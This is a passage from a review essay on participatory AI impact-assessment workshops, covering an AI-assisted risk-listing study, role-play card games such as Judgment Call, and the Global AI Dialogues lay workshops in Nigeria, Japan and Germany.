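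The corrected figure also overstates the increase, because the ArcLight groups with AI had three more members in total. Per person, they produced only about 11 per cent more. That figure slightly understates the increase, since a larger group has to share the same speaking time, so the fair figure lies somewhere between the two. The Salieri groups with and without AI were almost the same size, and the increase per person was still 39 per cent.

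For anyone who wants to find harms, the number of risks matters more than the total. The groups with AI listed 20 per cent more risks for Salieri, a chatbot, and 10 per cent more for ArcLight, a kidney system. Most of the other additions for Salieri were benefits, which more than doubled, and most of those for ArcLight were mitigations, which doubled.

Quality followed a similar pattern. Raters scored the Salieri risks from groups with AI higher for plausibility (3.86, against 3.56 without AI) and severity (3.56 against 3.30). The gap was widest for Salieri mitigations, which scored 3.94 for plausibility with AI and 3.31 without it. Most ArcLight scores hardly differed. Groups with AI produced risks that were more specific to the product (1.96 against 1.75 for uniqueness) and mitigations that seemed somewhat more effective, but the benefits they listed were less specific.

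Novelty barely changed for risks or mitigations on either product. The uniqueness scale measures whether a risk is specific to this use of AI, so ten notes about falling in love with Salieri could all score well on it. A longer list with the same average uniqueness is therefore not necessarily more diverse, although Govers and colleagues argue that it must be.

Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the tool. If that share held for Salieri, people wrote at least 181 of the 242 impacts themselves, more than the 163 from groups without AI. The tool may have prompted further ideas or saved time on sorting, or the groups using it may have had more to say anyway.

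Participants mostly used the tool when they were stuck or short of time, and several wanted to finish their own ideas first. They were most willing to let it do the sorting. One participant who used it under time pressure admitted that the team became "less critical of what the tool said". This is a drawback of help on request, because people ask for it when they are least inclined to check it. Govers and colleagues still conclude that a tool that waits to be asked works better than one that interrupts. Complaints about the early version make that believable, but the later version also had shorter texts and a simpler panel, and the final comparison did not test the two versions against each other.

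From reading the lists, the researchers had the impression that people's risks were more systemic and longer-term, while the AI's were mainly about what the model could and could not do. They give no count. The tool's instructions may explain much of the difference, since a model following them would be unlikely to describe a slow social harm such as the decline of friendship over twenty years. The instructions asked for one specific, actionable risk in under ten words, with details of how it would appear, and gave misreading CVs with non-English names as a good example.

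Fröhling and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model from the same family. They took it through a Futures Wheel whose last round explicitly asked for systemic consequences, and experts judged 93 per cent of the resulting risks to be systemic. Among people who worked alone and without AI, the share ranged from 12 to 43 per cent, apart from one set of risks that experts judged entirely systemic. Language models can therefore identify systemic risks as people do, but what they contribute depends heavily on what the organisers tell them to look for.

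Results for GPT-4.1 mini, a model from April 2025, may not hold for later models. Fröhling and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-5, which produced about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 from GPT-4.1 mini. A longer list is not necessarily better, but a model with more medical knowledge might well have helped more with ArcLight.

### Feeling better about Salieri

Participants also answered five questions before and after the session about how they would feel if they were responsible for assessing, designing or developing the product. Govers and colleagues adjusted the later answers for the earlier ones. After the session, Salieri participants who had used AI were less anxious than those who had not (1.77 out of 5 against 2.47). They also felt more in control and more confident about carrying out a risk assessment. They were more comfortable with using Salieri themselves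 or recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 against 1.97), though their score was still below the middle of the scale. With ArcLight there were no significant differences.

Govers and colleagues treat all this as improvement. Greater confidence in assessing risks may be one, if participants actually became better at it. Their greater readiness to recommend the product is harder to see as an improvement, because their groups had listed more risks than the others, and raters judged those risks more severe.

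The benefits listed may explain why participants' feelings differed between Salieri groups with and without AI. Groups with AI listed about seven benefits for every ten risks, and groups without it listed fewer than four. For ArcLight, the figures were about seven and six, and participants' feelings did not differ. Mitigations explain the difference less well, because AI doubled them for ArcLight and participants did not feel noticeably better. Still, some participants mentioned mitigations. One wrote afterwards of having more confidence because "engineers and developers are trying hard to mitigate potential risks".

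Salieri has no engineers, so the participants had been playing them. The efforts that reassured this person were notes the group had written in the previous hour or so, with some help from GPT-4.1. A workshop can apparently reassure people with promises that no company has made. With a real product, the company could at least keep those promises, and participants could ask a few months later which ones it had kept.

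The comparison is between groups with and without AI, and everyone attended a workshop, so it does not show that product-card workshops reassure people in general. It is also unclear whether playing an employee, as everyone did, made people fonder of the employer's product. Both questions would be easy to test by having half of the groups stop after listing risks and half answer as patients or journalists. Until then, a company that runs such a workshop should keep the list of risks and be wary of citing the participants' good mood in the product's favour.

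### One team per condition

Each combination of product, method and AI condition had only one team. Even so, the statistical models that Govers and colleagues describe account for the method and the presence of AI, but not for which team wrote an impact or who rated it.

This matters because impacts from one team have a lot in common. If a coordinator writes unusually clear notes, all thirty of the team's risks will be easy to engage with. An analysis that ignores teams will then count thirty pieces of evidence for the method, when there is really only one piece of evidence, and it is about the coordinator. Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole hospitals to a treatment. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains that people in the same group tend to resemble one another, so standard methods understate the uncertainty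 in the result.

By a rough calculation, allowing for differences between teams could nearly triple the standard error for plausibility. The three Salieri groups without AI wrote 80 risks, which at five raters each makes 400 ratings. If ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, and all 400 are independent, the standard error is 1/√400, or 0.05, which is the figure Govers and colleagues report. But if we make the modest assumption that 5 per cent of the variation in ratings comes from differences between teams, the usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per team (about 133) and ρ is the share of variation due to teams (0.05). This multiplies the variance by 7.6 and raises the standard error to about 0.14. With a similar correction for the groups that had AI, the difference in plausibility between 3.86 and 3.56 would be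 about one and a half times its standard error, less than the two or so that researchers usually want before they call a difference significant.

The teams also differed in AI expertise before they began. All 15 people in the Salieri groups with AI called themselves knowledgeable or expert about AI, compared with 12 of the 14 in the groups without it. Govers and colleagues do not say whether they assigned people to groups at random. They accounted for expertise when analyzing participants' feelings, but not when analyzing the impacts.

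The tool may still have helped. An increase of 48 per cent is large, and the ArcLight groups with AI also wrote more, so chance would have to explain both differences. The ten groups form five matched pairs, each with the same product and method, one with AI and one without. If the group with AI wrote more in all five pairs, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 32. Govers and colleagues have the ten totals that would show whether it did, but their published tables combine the groups.

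## Judgment Call and other role-play workshops: answering as someone else

Every group that assessed Salieri or ArcLight spoke for the company that made it. In Judgment Call, a card game for product teams, players who may well work for the company instead write reviews of its product as customers, bystanders or anyone else it might affect. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) bases the game on value sensitive design and on design fiction, which uses invented stories and objects to get people talking about a technology.

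Asking players for a product review makes sense because most people know what one sounds like. Reviewers have also normally used the product for a while, so players have to imagine using it in an ordinary week as well as when it fails.

### A hand of cards and a review

The team starts by choosing a product, either its own or an invented one, and listing the people with a stake in it. UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, a page in an online collection of ethics methods, divides them into direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. IoF2020's *Review Break Game Rules*, written for a farming and food version of the game, define direct stakeholders as people who use the product or otherwise interact with it, indirect stakeholders as people who are affected without interacting with it, and excluded stakeholders as people who cannot use it. For Larder, the kitchen camera, the owner is a direct stakeholder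 and a home help who comes twice a week is an indirect one. An 80-year-old woman with no living relatives is excluded because the app has nobody to call.

Each player then draws a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a star rating. The principles in the original deck are Microsoft's: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability. Suppose a player draws the home help, reliability and safety, and four stars. She might write:

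> Four stars. Mrs Doyle's son put this in at Christmas and it has been no trouble. He used to ring me every week to ask if she was eating, and now he just looks at his phone. I have my sandwich at her table on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and it has never given him a false alarm.

In the farming version, the players shuffle the finished reviews, read them aloud and listen for themes. Somebody who hears this one may ask how the camera identifies who is eating lunch. If it counts the home help's sandwich as Mrs Doyle's, then Mrs Doyle could skip lunch twice a week without setting off a call, and her son no longer rings the one person who would have noticed. The design concern is then that the camera must distinguish its owner from visitors. The player who wrote the review need not have seen this problem, since she was only trying to justify four stars.

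The rating card therefore affects what a review says as well as its tone. With a high rating, a player who would have complained about Larder has to think of someone who likes it, and a contented customer can describe a harm without recognising it. IoF2020's rules include an extreme case, a hacker who gives a product five stars because it offers a good chance to break in.

The same rules include two sample reviews of a device that tracks the position and temperature of wine in transit. One is from a small wine trader who likes the idea but can't afford to join. The trader also complains that the tracker reveals more problems during transport and that nobody has decided who will deal with them. This complaint is useful because it identifies work that a functioning tracker creates for other people, which an engineer testing the sensor would have no reason to look for. But the sample is meant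 to teach players the game, and a tired team with 15 minutes may write something much less useful.

*Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes the original procedure in more detail and adapts it for a digital version. The procedure has four stages of ten to fifteen minutes each, in which players identify stakeholders, write reviews, identify problems and find solutions. Before writing, a player imagines features that the product might have, and then an experience someone might have with them. Players can therefore invent parts of the product as well as the reviewer's life, which helps when the card is only three sentences long. However, a harm can then depend on a feature nobody planned. If one player imagines that Larder has a microphone, for example, the team has to decide whether the review is a warning or a misunderstanding.

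The players choose which ideas to take forward by asking which have the most impact, which are the most problematic, which involve existing potential for harm and which keep coming up. The last question seems a poor guide, since how often an idea comes up depends on the roles drawn and the product. Only one player may draw the home help, so her sandwich will come up once, while privacy will come up repeatedly because the product is a camera.

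Govers and colleagues object that Judgment Call helps teams identify dilemmas, risks and benefits but does not cover the full range of impacts and mitigations that an assessment needs. This criticism is slightly harsh, since the game includes a stage for solutions. Still, players of the original version finish by agreeing on a single best solution, whereas the Salieri groups without AI wrote an average of 18 mitigations each.

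Ballard and colleagues designed Judgment Call for product teams, but Seo and colleagues tried their version on 45 science and engineering undergraduates in South Korea, none of them in their first year. Each group of three students joined an online discussion with three characters run by the language model GPT-4o: a social-welfare student concerned with care, a philosophy student concerned with duty and an engineering student concerned with practicality. Another agent moderated. The students discussed a product from the television series *Black Mirror*, a lens that records its wearer's memories. They took the role of its engineers in the discussion but wrote their reviews as stakeholders.

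Seo and colleagues report that the workshop improved the students' ethical sensitivity, which they measured with a questionnaire containing statements such as "I am aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups". People who have just spent an hour discussing who a product might disadvantage will probably agree with that statement more readily, whether or not they have become better at spotting such products. The number and quality of the problems the students identified would be more informative.

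### Imagining a role, writing in it and acting it out

Organisers use "role-play" for activities that require very different levels of involvement. Someone can imagine a role alone, by thinking about Larder as Mrs Doyle might. Someone can write in the role, as Judgment Call players do, which takes more commitment because a reviewer has to describe specific events. Or several people can take different roles and respond to one another, which a written review doesn't allow. For example, someone playing Mrs Doyle's son can say that he never trusted the home help.

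The teaching kit in *Value Cards* (2020) includes this kind of interaction. Students discuss an algorithm that predicts whether people will reoffend, using persona cards for judges, defendants, community members and fairness advocates. The cards list what each person cares about and include brief advice on talking productively with the others. Each persona prioritizes a different measure of the algorithm's performance, so the students have something to disagree about immediately. This focus makes the defendant rather one-dimensional, since someone facing prison has concerns beyond an error rate.

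Primlani, Blythe and Marshall (2025), in *Design Courts*, ran three mock trials in which a fictional device was the subject of a lawsuit. The opposing legal and ethical arguments centred on privacy, reciprocity and intent. Unlike the Salieri workshops, a trial assigns someone to attack the product. But a lawsuit also needs a plaintiff, an injury and someone to blame. Larder could easily end up in court over a leaked video, but it is hard to see who would sue over old people in general getting fewer telephone calls from their children.

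Haghighi and colleagues (2023) developed a workshop at Stanford with more than 100 participants. It combined role-play with speculative artefacts, which are objects made as if they came from an imagined future. They also had to consider differences of power, which matter more once people interact, because a junior designer who plays a regulator still works for the manager who plays the patient.

### Role thinking and the forecasting experiments

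People often advise negotiators to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Green and Armstrong called this "role thinking" and tested it in their 2011 paper *Role Thinking* by asking people to predict the decisions made in nine conflicts.

| How people made the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Role thinking, 27 naval postgraduates (the experts) | 31% |
| Role thinking, 103 second-year students (the novices) | 33% |
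| Groups of novices playing the parties and interacting | 60% |

Thinking hard about the other side was barely more accurate than guessing, and the experts did no better. Knowledge at Wharton describes earlier experiments with similar results. People without help predicted 27 per cent of the decisions correctly and 21 game theorists predicted 28 per cent, while predictions from 352 students who role-played were right 61 per cent of the time on average.

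This is likely because the outcome of a conflict depends on how each side reacts to the other. A group can play out several rounds of offers and refusals that one person would have trouble keeping track of.

These experiments apply only partly to product cards. Each conflict had one actual outcome, so a prediction was either right or wrong. A workshop collects things that could happen, and a player who wrongly expects Mrs Doyle to unplug Larder has still thought of something another owner might do. Role thinking could therefore be poor at prediction but still useful for listing harms. However, the results give good reason to distrust a player's opinion about which harm is most likely if the player formed it by imagining a role.

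Interacting probably helps most with harms that arise when people respond to one another, as when patients work out how ArcLight ranks them and hospitals try to stop them exploiting the ranking. A group playing patients, doctors and administrators might well discover moves that none of its members had thought of alone. Role-play is much less likely to reveal technical errors, such as a camera mistaking soup for an empty bowl.

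### Permission to criticise

One argument for role-play is that it lets people say things they would find awkward to say as themselves. In Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the leader of the company's Ethics & Society organisation recommends Judgment Call partly because people tend to avoid conflict and a game can provide a safe space for it. The procedure gives this idea some support. In IoF2020's version, players sign their reviews with the stakeholder's name, and someone else may read the shuffled reviews aloud. A junior engineer who thinks the company should not sell Larder can say so in a one-star review, and because she drew the rating from a deck, nobody can hold it against her.

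Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, studied this permission to criticise, or "license to critique", in four existing teams with a total of 16 members. Two teams were from an American technology company, one was from a European media-streaming company, and one was a group of activists concerned with policing and prison technology. All four had discussed AI ethics before, and nearly all members had a postgraduate degree or were studying for one, so they were not lay participants.

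The teams played *What Could Go Wrong?*, by Martelaro and Ju. One card names an automated technology, such as autonomous food delivery, and players add cards that name a user group or an unusual event, such as blind users or locusts. They then discuss what could go wrong. Each team played three to eight rounds in an hour and a half. Afterwards, Widder and colleagues interviewed all but one of the players individually about how the game compared with their team's usual discussions.

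Widder and colleagues found that the game could broaden the conversation but was unlikely to change a product directly. In ordinary discussions, people's willingness to criticise depended on who held power in the team and on what the team regarded as within its "scope". Changing a product that colleagues have spent a year on can be much harder than talking about locusts in a game. The researchers suggest that a game may be more useful for helping critics in a team find one another, so that they can act together later.

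Players of *What Could Go Wrong?* discuss a blind user without having to speak as one. If the conversation still broadened, a hypothetical setting may provide much of the freedom to speak that supporters of role-play attribute to playing a role. A role might add further protection, but this study can't show how much.

Decision makers may also ignore the results of a realistic role-play. *Role Playing*, a guide to forecasting decisions, recounts that senior American officers used role-play to test plans for bombing North Vietnam. They concluded that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing at all would be better than bombing. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway.

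Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) make a related criticism in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*. They examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, including Judgment Call, and found that many relied on individual reflection or team discussion without explaining how either would change what an organisation does. Only one offered resources to help employees organise for more power at work. The criticism is fair if a company presents Judgment Call as its way of controlling harm, but it matters less if a team that already has the authority to change its product plays the game before deciding what to build.

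The ethical principle on each player's card can also restrict criticism. Widder and colleagues draw on research suggesting that official standards make some complaints legitimate and leave others out. They cite a satirical paper by Keyes and colleagues about a system that is fair, accountable and transparent but would still "turn the elderly into high-nutrient slurry". A player who has drawn transparency might ask whether Larder's owner knows about the camera but never ask whether a camera is a decent substitute for a visit. Organisers can change the deck, as IoF2020 did to include sustainability and social desirability. Any deck will leave something out, but organisers could easily remedy this by adding a blank principle card.

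### Speaking for people who are not there

Role-play also makes a team think about people it might have forgotten. Engineers who list Larder's risks as themselves may never mention the home help, but in Judgment Call somebody may have to write several sentences as her. Excluded stakeholders benefit most from this, because a product's makers normally hear from its users, and the woman with no relatives will never be a user. Some stakeholders could not attend a workshop at all, such as livestock, which IoF2020 includes in its examples of direct stakeholders.

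But players can pay attention to a role without knowing much about it. A player who knows nothing about home helps will fill the gap, often with a stereotype, and drawing roles at random makes this more likely because people do not choose roles they understand. *A matter of perspective*, an article from the accountants' association ACCA, describes 25 experiments in which Epley and colleagues asked a total of 2,816 Americans and Israelis to predict other people's thoughts, feelings and preferences. Taking the other person's perspective never improved accuracy and seemed to reduce it. Thinking carefully from another person's point of view can make a mistaken idea of them worse.

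This evidence is more damaging to role-play than the experiments on conflicts, because reviews and empathy maps consist largely of thoughts, feelings and preferences. The best response is to treat a review as a question to investigate. The sandwich problem does not depend on what home helps are like, so an engineer can test whether the camera confuses two people, and someone can ask a few home helps whether they eat at work. A review in which the home help feels "spied on" is harder to use, because the player may only be describing how they would feel themselves.

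Microsoft partly accepts the objection, warning in its article that the game does not replace user research and that lived experience shapes what people can imagine. Its toolkit also includes Community Jury, in which people whom a technology would affect question the product team and work with it on solutions. A neutral person moderates the session, which lasts at least an hour and a half to three hours. This is a better way to find out what home helps think. However, Wong and colleagues found that the jury's instructions, like those of other toolkits, did not explain how to identify the right people or work with them.

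A jury also takes more arranging than a card game, and a company may not want to show outsiders a week-old idea. Role-play is defensible at that stage, provided that everyone remembers who wrote the reviews. In an hour, six engineers can write a dozen reviews as home helps, patients and grandmothers, and a manager who sees only the reviews could easily think such people had been consulted. Writing the player's actual job on the back of each review would prevent this, but it would also remove some of the anonymity that makes criticism easier.

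### Whether the role itself finds more harms

No study seems to isolate the effect of a role on the harms people list. Judgment Call changes several things at once, because players write separately, justify a rating they did not choose and describe one particular person. Writing separately could by itself increase the number of ideas, because nobody has to wait to speak. The students in Seo and colleagues' study also had artificial classmates suggesting ideas.

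The nearest thing to a test is Govers and colleagues' comparison of Empathy Mapping with free-form brainstorming. Empathy Mapping scored higher for Salieri, but participants in both conditions were already playing company employees. Those who used Empathy Mapping also had six fields to fill in and ready-made characters to start from, either of which could have helped.

A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same card and the same time to write alone, and vary only whether they wrote as themselves or as the home help. Real home helps would have to judge the results alongside the usual raters, because raters who share a stereotype of home helps are likely to find it plausible.

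## The Global AI Dialogues: lay groups in Nigeria, Japan and Germany

The Global AI Dialogues, a series of workshops led from the Technical University of Munich, invite members of the public to speak for themselves. This avoids some of the guesswork in Judgment Call, where an engineer playing a home help has to imagine what home helps think. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops held in Lagos, Tokyo and Munich in July and August 2024 about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request.

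Each group started from a what-if question about a whole area of life, such as education, and ended with a plan for reaching a future its members wanted. The groups had no product card or role instruction. A total of 76 people took part in 14 groups: 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. Participants received 37,500 naira (about $24) in Nigeria, 4,000 yen (about $28) in Japan and €50 in Germany.

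The workshops lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany and three and a half in Japan. Of the 150-minute difference, 115 minutes came from spending less time on lunch, breaks and administration. The Japanese groups spent 35 fewer minutes on exercises, including 15 fewer on listing consequences.

### Who came

Hohendanner and colleagues define lay people as members of the public, with or without specialised knowledge of AI. The organisers advertised through university mailing lists and posters in all three countries. They also used neighbourhood centres and senior citizens' representatives in Germany, a publisher's mailing list in Japan, and the facilitators' own contacts in Nigeria. They selected participants from those who registered so that each group would have a mix of genders, ages and levels of AI knowledge.

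These groups were much closer to the general public than the Salieri and ArcLight groups, most of whose members knew AI well. Only about 15 of the 76 participants called themselves knowledgeable about AI or better. The total is approximate because the German figures add up to 25 people instead of 23. But 54 of the 76 had a bachelor's degree, and Hohendanner and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was "rather educated". Ages also varied by country, with seven of the Germans 65 or older and at least 19 of the 30 Nigerians under 35.

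The participants already liked AI when they arrived. Their average attitude towards it ranged from 3.88 to 4.15 out of 5 across the countries, and about four in five had used it to generate text. This is hard to avoid with volunteers, since people who dislike AI or find it boring have little reason to sign up.

### Local news and a what-if question

After some short talks, each group used a chatbot to write a greeting card from its city to participants in the other countries, and an image generator to illustrate it. More than a fifth of the German participants had never used generative AI, so they needed some experience of it before discussing its consequences, although making a greeting card is a very harmless use.

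Facilitators then introduced three data cards, short summaries of recent news, one each on education, public services, and arts and culture. The researchers in each country chose local stories where possible and tried to include both successes and failures. For example, the Nigerian card on public services described both a tool that summarises cases for officials and a New York City chatbot that had wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

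The German card on public services was less balanced. It said that chatbots could take over around half of call centre requests but mentioned no drawbacks, even though the news article it was based on had a headline about AI replacing 165,000 people.

A data card only reports what is already happening, so the product for the group to assess comes from the what-if question attached to it. The education question was "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" The other two were about what would happen if generative AI systems were established in public services, or in arts, culture and the creative industries.

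Ten of the 14 groups chose education, including all five in Nigeria. Three chose public services and one chose arts and culture. Hohendanner and colleagues suggest that Nigerian news coverage, which concentrates on education, may have influenced the Nigerian groups. Groups may also have chosen education because only that question named something people could picture, or because the organisers had recruited largely through universities.

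In Tokyo College's slightly different account of the Japanese workshop (*Event Report*, 2024), each group created its own question by choosing a context. About 60 people attended that day, including groups that discussed facial recognition or systems for responding to child abuse.

A what-if question makes it easier to discuss institutions, but a product card is better for finding faults in a particular design. If a group discussing Larder, the kitchen camera, were asked, "What if cameras like this were standard for everyone over seventy who lives alone?", it would probably talk about councils cutting home visits, and about whether an old man who refused a camera would seem to be hiding something. It would be much less likely to notice that the camera might count the home help's sandwich as Mrs Doyle's lunch.

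The question also leaves much more for participants to invent. One group might imagine a learning companion that helps with homework after school, and another might imagine one that replaces the teacher. If the first group worries less about job losses, that may be only because it imagined a different product, not because its members hold different values.

### From consequences to a plan

The groups wrote consequences in rings, as in a Futures Wheel, on a worksheet with space for four. When a group seemed to be running out of ideas, the facilitator introduced four risk impulse cards. Each covered a category of risk from academic research, with critical questions and a short example of the problem in an existing system.

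Each participant then had three or four votes for the consequences most worth discussing, and any consequence with at least one vote went forward. Someone who knew about a harm that nobody else in the room had encountered could therefore move it forward with her own vote. Under the Rule of Unanimity, she would have had to convince everyone else.

The group sorted the chosen consequences into positive and negative, placed each on a chart of likelihood and severity, and wrote down its reasons. Facilitators also took notes on why people held their views, since groups often record a conclusion without the argument behind it.

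Next, the group agreed on an aim for society and mapped the people and institutions connected with it. Using a worksheet, they considered who would benefit, who was responsible, what actions would help, what could stand in the way, what would motivate those responsible, and who might be harmed. Finally, the group did backcasting, which means starting from a desired future and working backwards to the steps that could lead there. They had prompt cards with ideas for these steps: a new law, an innovation, action by citizens, or an incident that changes people's minds.

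One German group that discussed education listed individual support for learners as a benefit because this was already happening. It also expected that AI would help with creative work and that schools would teach people to use AI thoughtfully. The first risk it listed was that people without suitable devices or digital education would be shut out. The second was overreliance, because quick answers are convenient and can lead to tunnel vision. The third was a lack of contact between people, such as "recognition or criticism".

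The third risk is the most interesting. A learning companion could explain fractions well to a girl who had struggled with them for weeks, but she might have no teacher who noticed that she finally understood them.

The group wanted generative AI to be an accessible way to support individual learning, while preventing overreliance and maintaining relationships between people. In its desired future, AI is a common good and schools teach how to use it. The aim includes all the good things and excludes all the bad ones, partly because the worksheet supplied a sentence with one gap for the benefits to achieve and another for the harms to mitigate. But some benefits bring harms with them. If children like a learning companion because they no longer have to wait for the teacher, they will also spend less time with the teacher, and the group could complete the sentence without deciding whether the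 benefit or the harm mattered more.

Hohendanner and colleagues then turned the groups' risks and benefits into requirements for AI. They coded the lack of recognition and criticism as a need to retain "interpersonal relations / sociality", and later merged it into a broader requirement to preserve social and cultural goods, including books and the arts. This coding makes it possible to compare 14 groups, but the final list leaves out details such as the girl and her fractions.

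The researchers report the German groups' measures together, most of which are general, such as AI literacy programmes, regulation and funding. One Nigerian group was more specific. It proposed a new AI sub-department in the Ministry of Education to draft rules for schools, and wanted school boards to limit the use of AI as a learning companion. This plan is easier to dispute or cost than a general call for AI literacy.

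### What the groups wanted

The main benefit in all three countries was access to something valuable. In education this meant knowledge, often through teaching that adapts to the learner, and in public services it meant simpler procedures and better advice. The German group that discussed the arts hoped that people without money or special training would find it easier to enjoy and make art.

The requirements below show what the groups thought AI would need in order to benefit society. The numbers are groups, not people.

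| Requirement | Nigeria (5 groups) | Japan (4 groups) | Germany (5 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Education and reflective use | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Safety and robustness | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Privacy protection | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Governance structures | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Awareness of generative AI | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ecological awareness | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Most of these requirements address risks. Groups feared that people without devices, money or digital skills would fall behind, that users would stop thinking for themselves, and that AI would give wrong or biased answers. They also expected some workers to lose their jobs, including teachers and, in one Nigerian group, booksellers. Only the German group in the table and one Nigerian group mentioned harm to the environment. The Nigerian group listed the environment among those who might lose out.

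All 14 groups held governments and other political actors responsible for the measures. Ten also named people who would introduce or run the systems locally, such as school boards and public administrators. Only five named researchers or the technology industry.

The worksheet strongly influenced these answers, because participants were answering a question about what aim "societies dealing with the technology" should strive for. The Salieri and ArcLight instructions focused on developers instead, so each set of instructions largely determined who would have to act. The Dialogues could therefore be of little use to a company that wants a list of design changes, and the Salieri boards of little use to a ministry.

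Holding a government responsible for a job is also different from trusting it, since people can expect it to do the job badly. In the survey after the workshop, 93 per cent of Nigerian respondents trusted their government institutions very little or not at all, and four of the five Nigerian groups named political interests, mainly a lack of political will, as an obstacle. The proposed sub-department would therefore belong to a government that most Nigerian respondents distrusted. When asked whom they would trust to make AI safe, 72 per cent of Nigerians chose the companies that develop it, while 74 per cent of Germans and 70 per cent of Japanese chose an international institute run by experts.

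### Differences between countries

When discussing access, Nigerian participants talked about the cost of AI tools and unreliable internet connections, while Japanese and German participants were more concerned with digital skills. In Japan, inequality came up more than bias. All five Nigerian groups wanted to encourage people to use generative AI, which no group elsewhere listed as a requirement. German groups talked most about regulation. Hohendanner and colleagues suggest this may be because recent European laws have made regulation seem a normal way to guide technology.

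In making these comparisons, the researchers do not claim that their participants represent lay people in general or the population of any city or country. They also warn that nationality is a poor substitute for culture, and that the three samples differed in age, education and willingness to attend such an event.

The groups' choice of topics also makes the countries harder to compare. Every Nigerian group discussed education, but three of the five German groups did not. German groups may have raised privacy more often because two of them discussed public services, where an application for benefits can include someone's income and medical history. Comparing only the education groups would leave five from Nigeria, three from Japan and two from Germany.

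The groups had also read different data cards. The Nigerian education card described schools that struggled with basic technology and needed better broadband first. Nigerian groups then asked for affordable tools and better connections. The German card described a learning assistant that adapts to a student's rhythm. German groups then hoped for teaching that adapts to the learner's pace, though the word "personal" in the what-if question may also have prompted this.

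The cards may have given the groups these ideas. But the researchers took the cards from local news, and Nigerians would know about bad internet connections without reading a card. The Japanese education card warned about false information, yet only one of the four Japanese groups raised safety and robustness, so participants did not simply repeat what they had read. Giving the Nigerian card to a few groups in Munich would help separate the effect of the card from that of the country.

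Data cards therefore seed the discussion, even though they look like background reading. Local stories help people relate a technology to their own lives, which is a good reason to use them in a single city. For an international comparison, it would be safer to also give every group one shared card.

### Handing out risks halfway through

Hohendanner and colleagues introduced the risk impulse cards to bring in criticism from academic research and counter overly optimistic stories that participants might have heard. This seems reasonable, because the cards followed a cheerful session with a chatbot and an image generator.

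The timing was also sensible, because the groups wrote down their own ideas before they saw examples they might fixate on. But each facilitator had to judge when a group had run out of ideas, and people can fall silent because they are tired or don't want to contradict the last speaker. In those cases, the cards might displace an idea that the group would have raised a minute later.

It is hard to tell whether the cards widened the lists. The researchers tried them in a one-hour test with eight students in Germany and thought they improved the discussion. In the main study, every group was supposed to get the cards, and the published results do not separate the consequences participants listed before seeing them from those listed after. Zhou and colleagues later tested seed material in an experiment.

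The cards could also have influenced the vote. People voted soon after, while the risks on the cards were fresh in their minds, and a printed risk with a real example may look more serious than a neighbour's handwritten note. This effect probably had limits, because the groups didn't raise every risk in the cards' sources. One of those sources, Bird and colleagues' list of risks from image generators, has a category for misinformation and disinformation. The groups worried about wrong answers, but none explicitly mentioned disinformation, meaning false information spread on purpose.

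Facilitators could easily have collected better evidence by handing out sticky notes in a different colour with the cards. They could then have counted how many of the later ideas were new, how many matched a category on the cards, and how many received votes.

### Telling groups that the technology is "not a must"

In an earlier test of part of the procedure, all 40 students in Germany imagined a future with generative AI. The researchers therefore added a note to the worksheet on aims, telling groups that applying the technology "is not a must". All 14 groups still included generative AI. In the survey afterwards, between 96 and 100 per cent of respondents in each country agreed that it could be part of a desirable future.

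Hohendanner and colleagues find this noteworthy because they had left room for a future without it, but in practice there was little room. By the time participants read the note, they had listed, voted on and rated the consequences of a world in which generative AI was already established. They also had to complete a sentence about how to secure its benefits and reduce its harms. A group that decided against learning companions would have had to set aside much of its work and ignore the suggested wording.

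The survey question was also easy to agree with. Someone who wants to ban AI from primary schools but likes using it to translate letters could honestly say that AI "could be part of" a desirable future.

The worksheet is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. Participants had favourable views before they started, and in their individual survey responses they rated the use of generative AI in education positively in all three countries. Some were willing to oppose other uses, with about 16 per cent of Nigerian respondents and 15 per cent of German respondents against or somewhat against its use in the arts. It is therefore plausible that these volunteers wanted generative AI in some form, but there is much less reason to think that the groups seriously considered doing without it.

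### Facial recognition and three more countries

The organisers held further workshops in India, Mexico and Bolivia later in 2024. According to the Centre for Communication Governance's *Global AI Dialogues Workshop*, the Indian workshop was held at the National Law University in Delhi, where facilitators observed small groups and collected their responses. In a short 2025 paper, *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures*, Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags counted 284 participants across all six countries. The organisers again aimed for a mix of genders, ages and levels of AI knowledge.

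Some groups in the series discussed facial processing, which includes software that recognises people from their faces. One of their what-if questions was what would happen if the police used it as an established tool. Ullstein and colleagues report first results from Nigeria, Japan, Germany, India and Bolivia, but their results from the generative AI groups cover only the original three countries.

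Participants mostly expected facial processing to make public places safer and life more convenient. They also listed misuse, inaccurate results, economic and environmental risks, and a loss of rights, including the possibility that people would change their behaviour. They proposed measures such as opt-out policies and limits on when anyone may use the technology. Indian and German participants were more critical than those in Bolivia, Nigeria and Japan.

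Depending on the country, 75 to 100 per cent of participants thought facial processing could be part of a desirable future. The lower end of this range is well below the figures for generative AI, although the procedure was nearly the same. People could evidently complete all the exercises and still say no, which makes the agreement about generative AI somewhat more credible.

Ullstein and colleagues write that participants considered whether the technology could be part of a desirable future and, "if so", discussed who should act and what measures to take. A group that said no may therefore have had little left to discuss. But a group that wanted to keep facial recognition out of policing would have needed the planning exercise as much as any other, because a ban would also take a law, someone to enforce it and probably a long dispute with the police.

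## PARTICIP-AI: inventing the use, and imagining that it is never built

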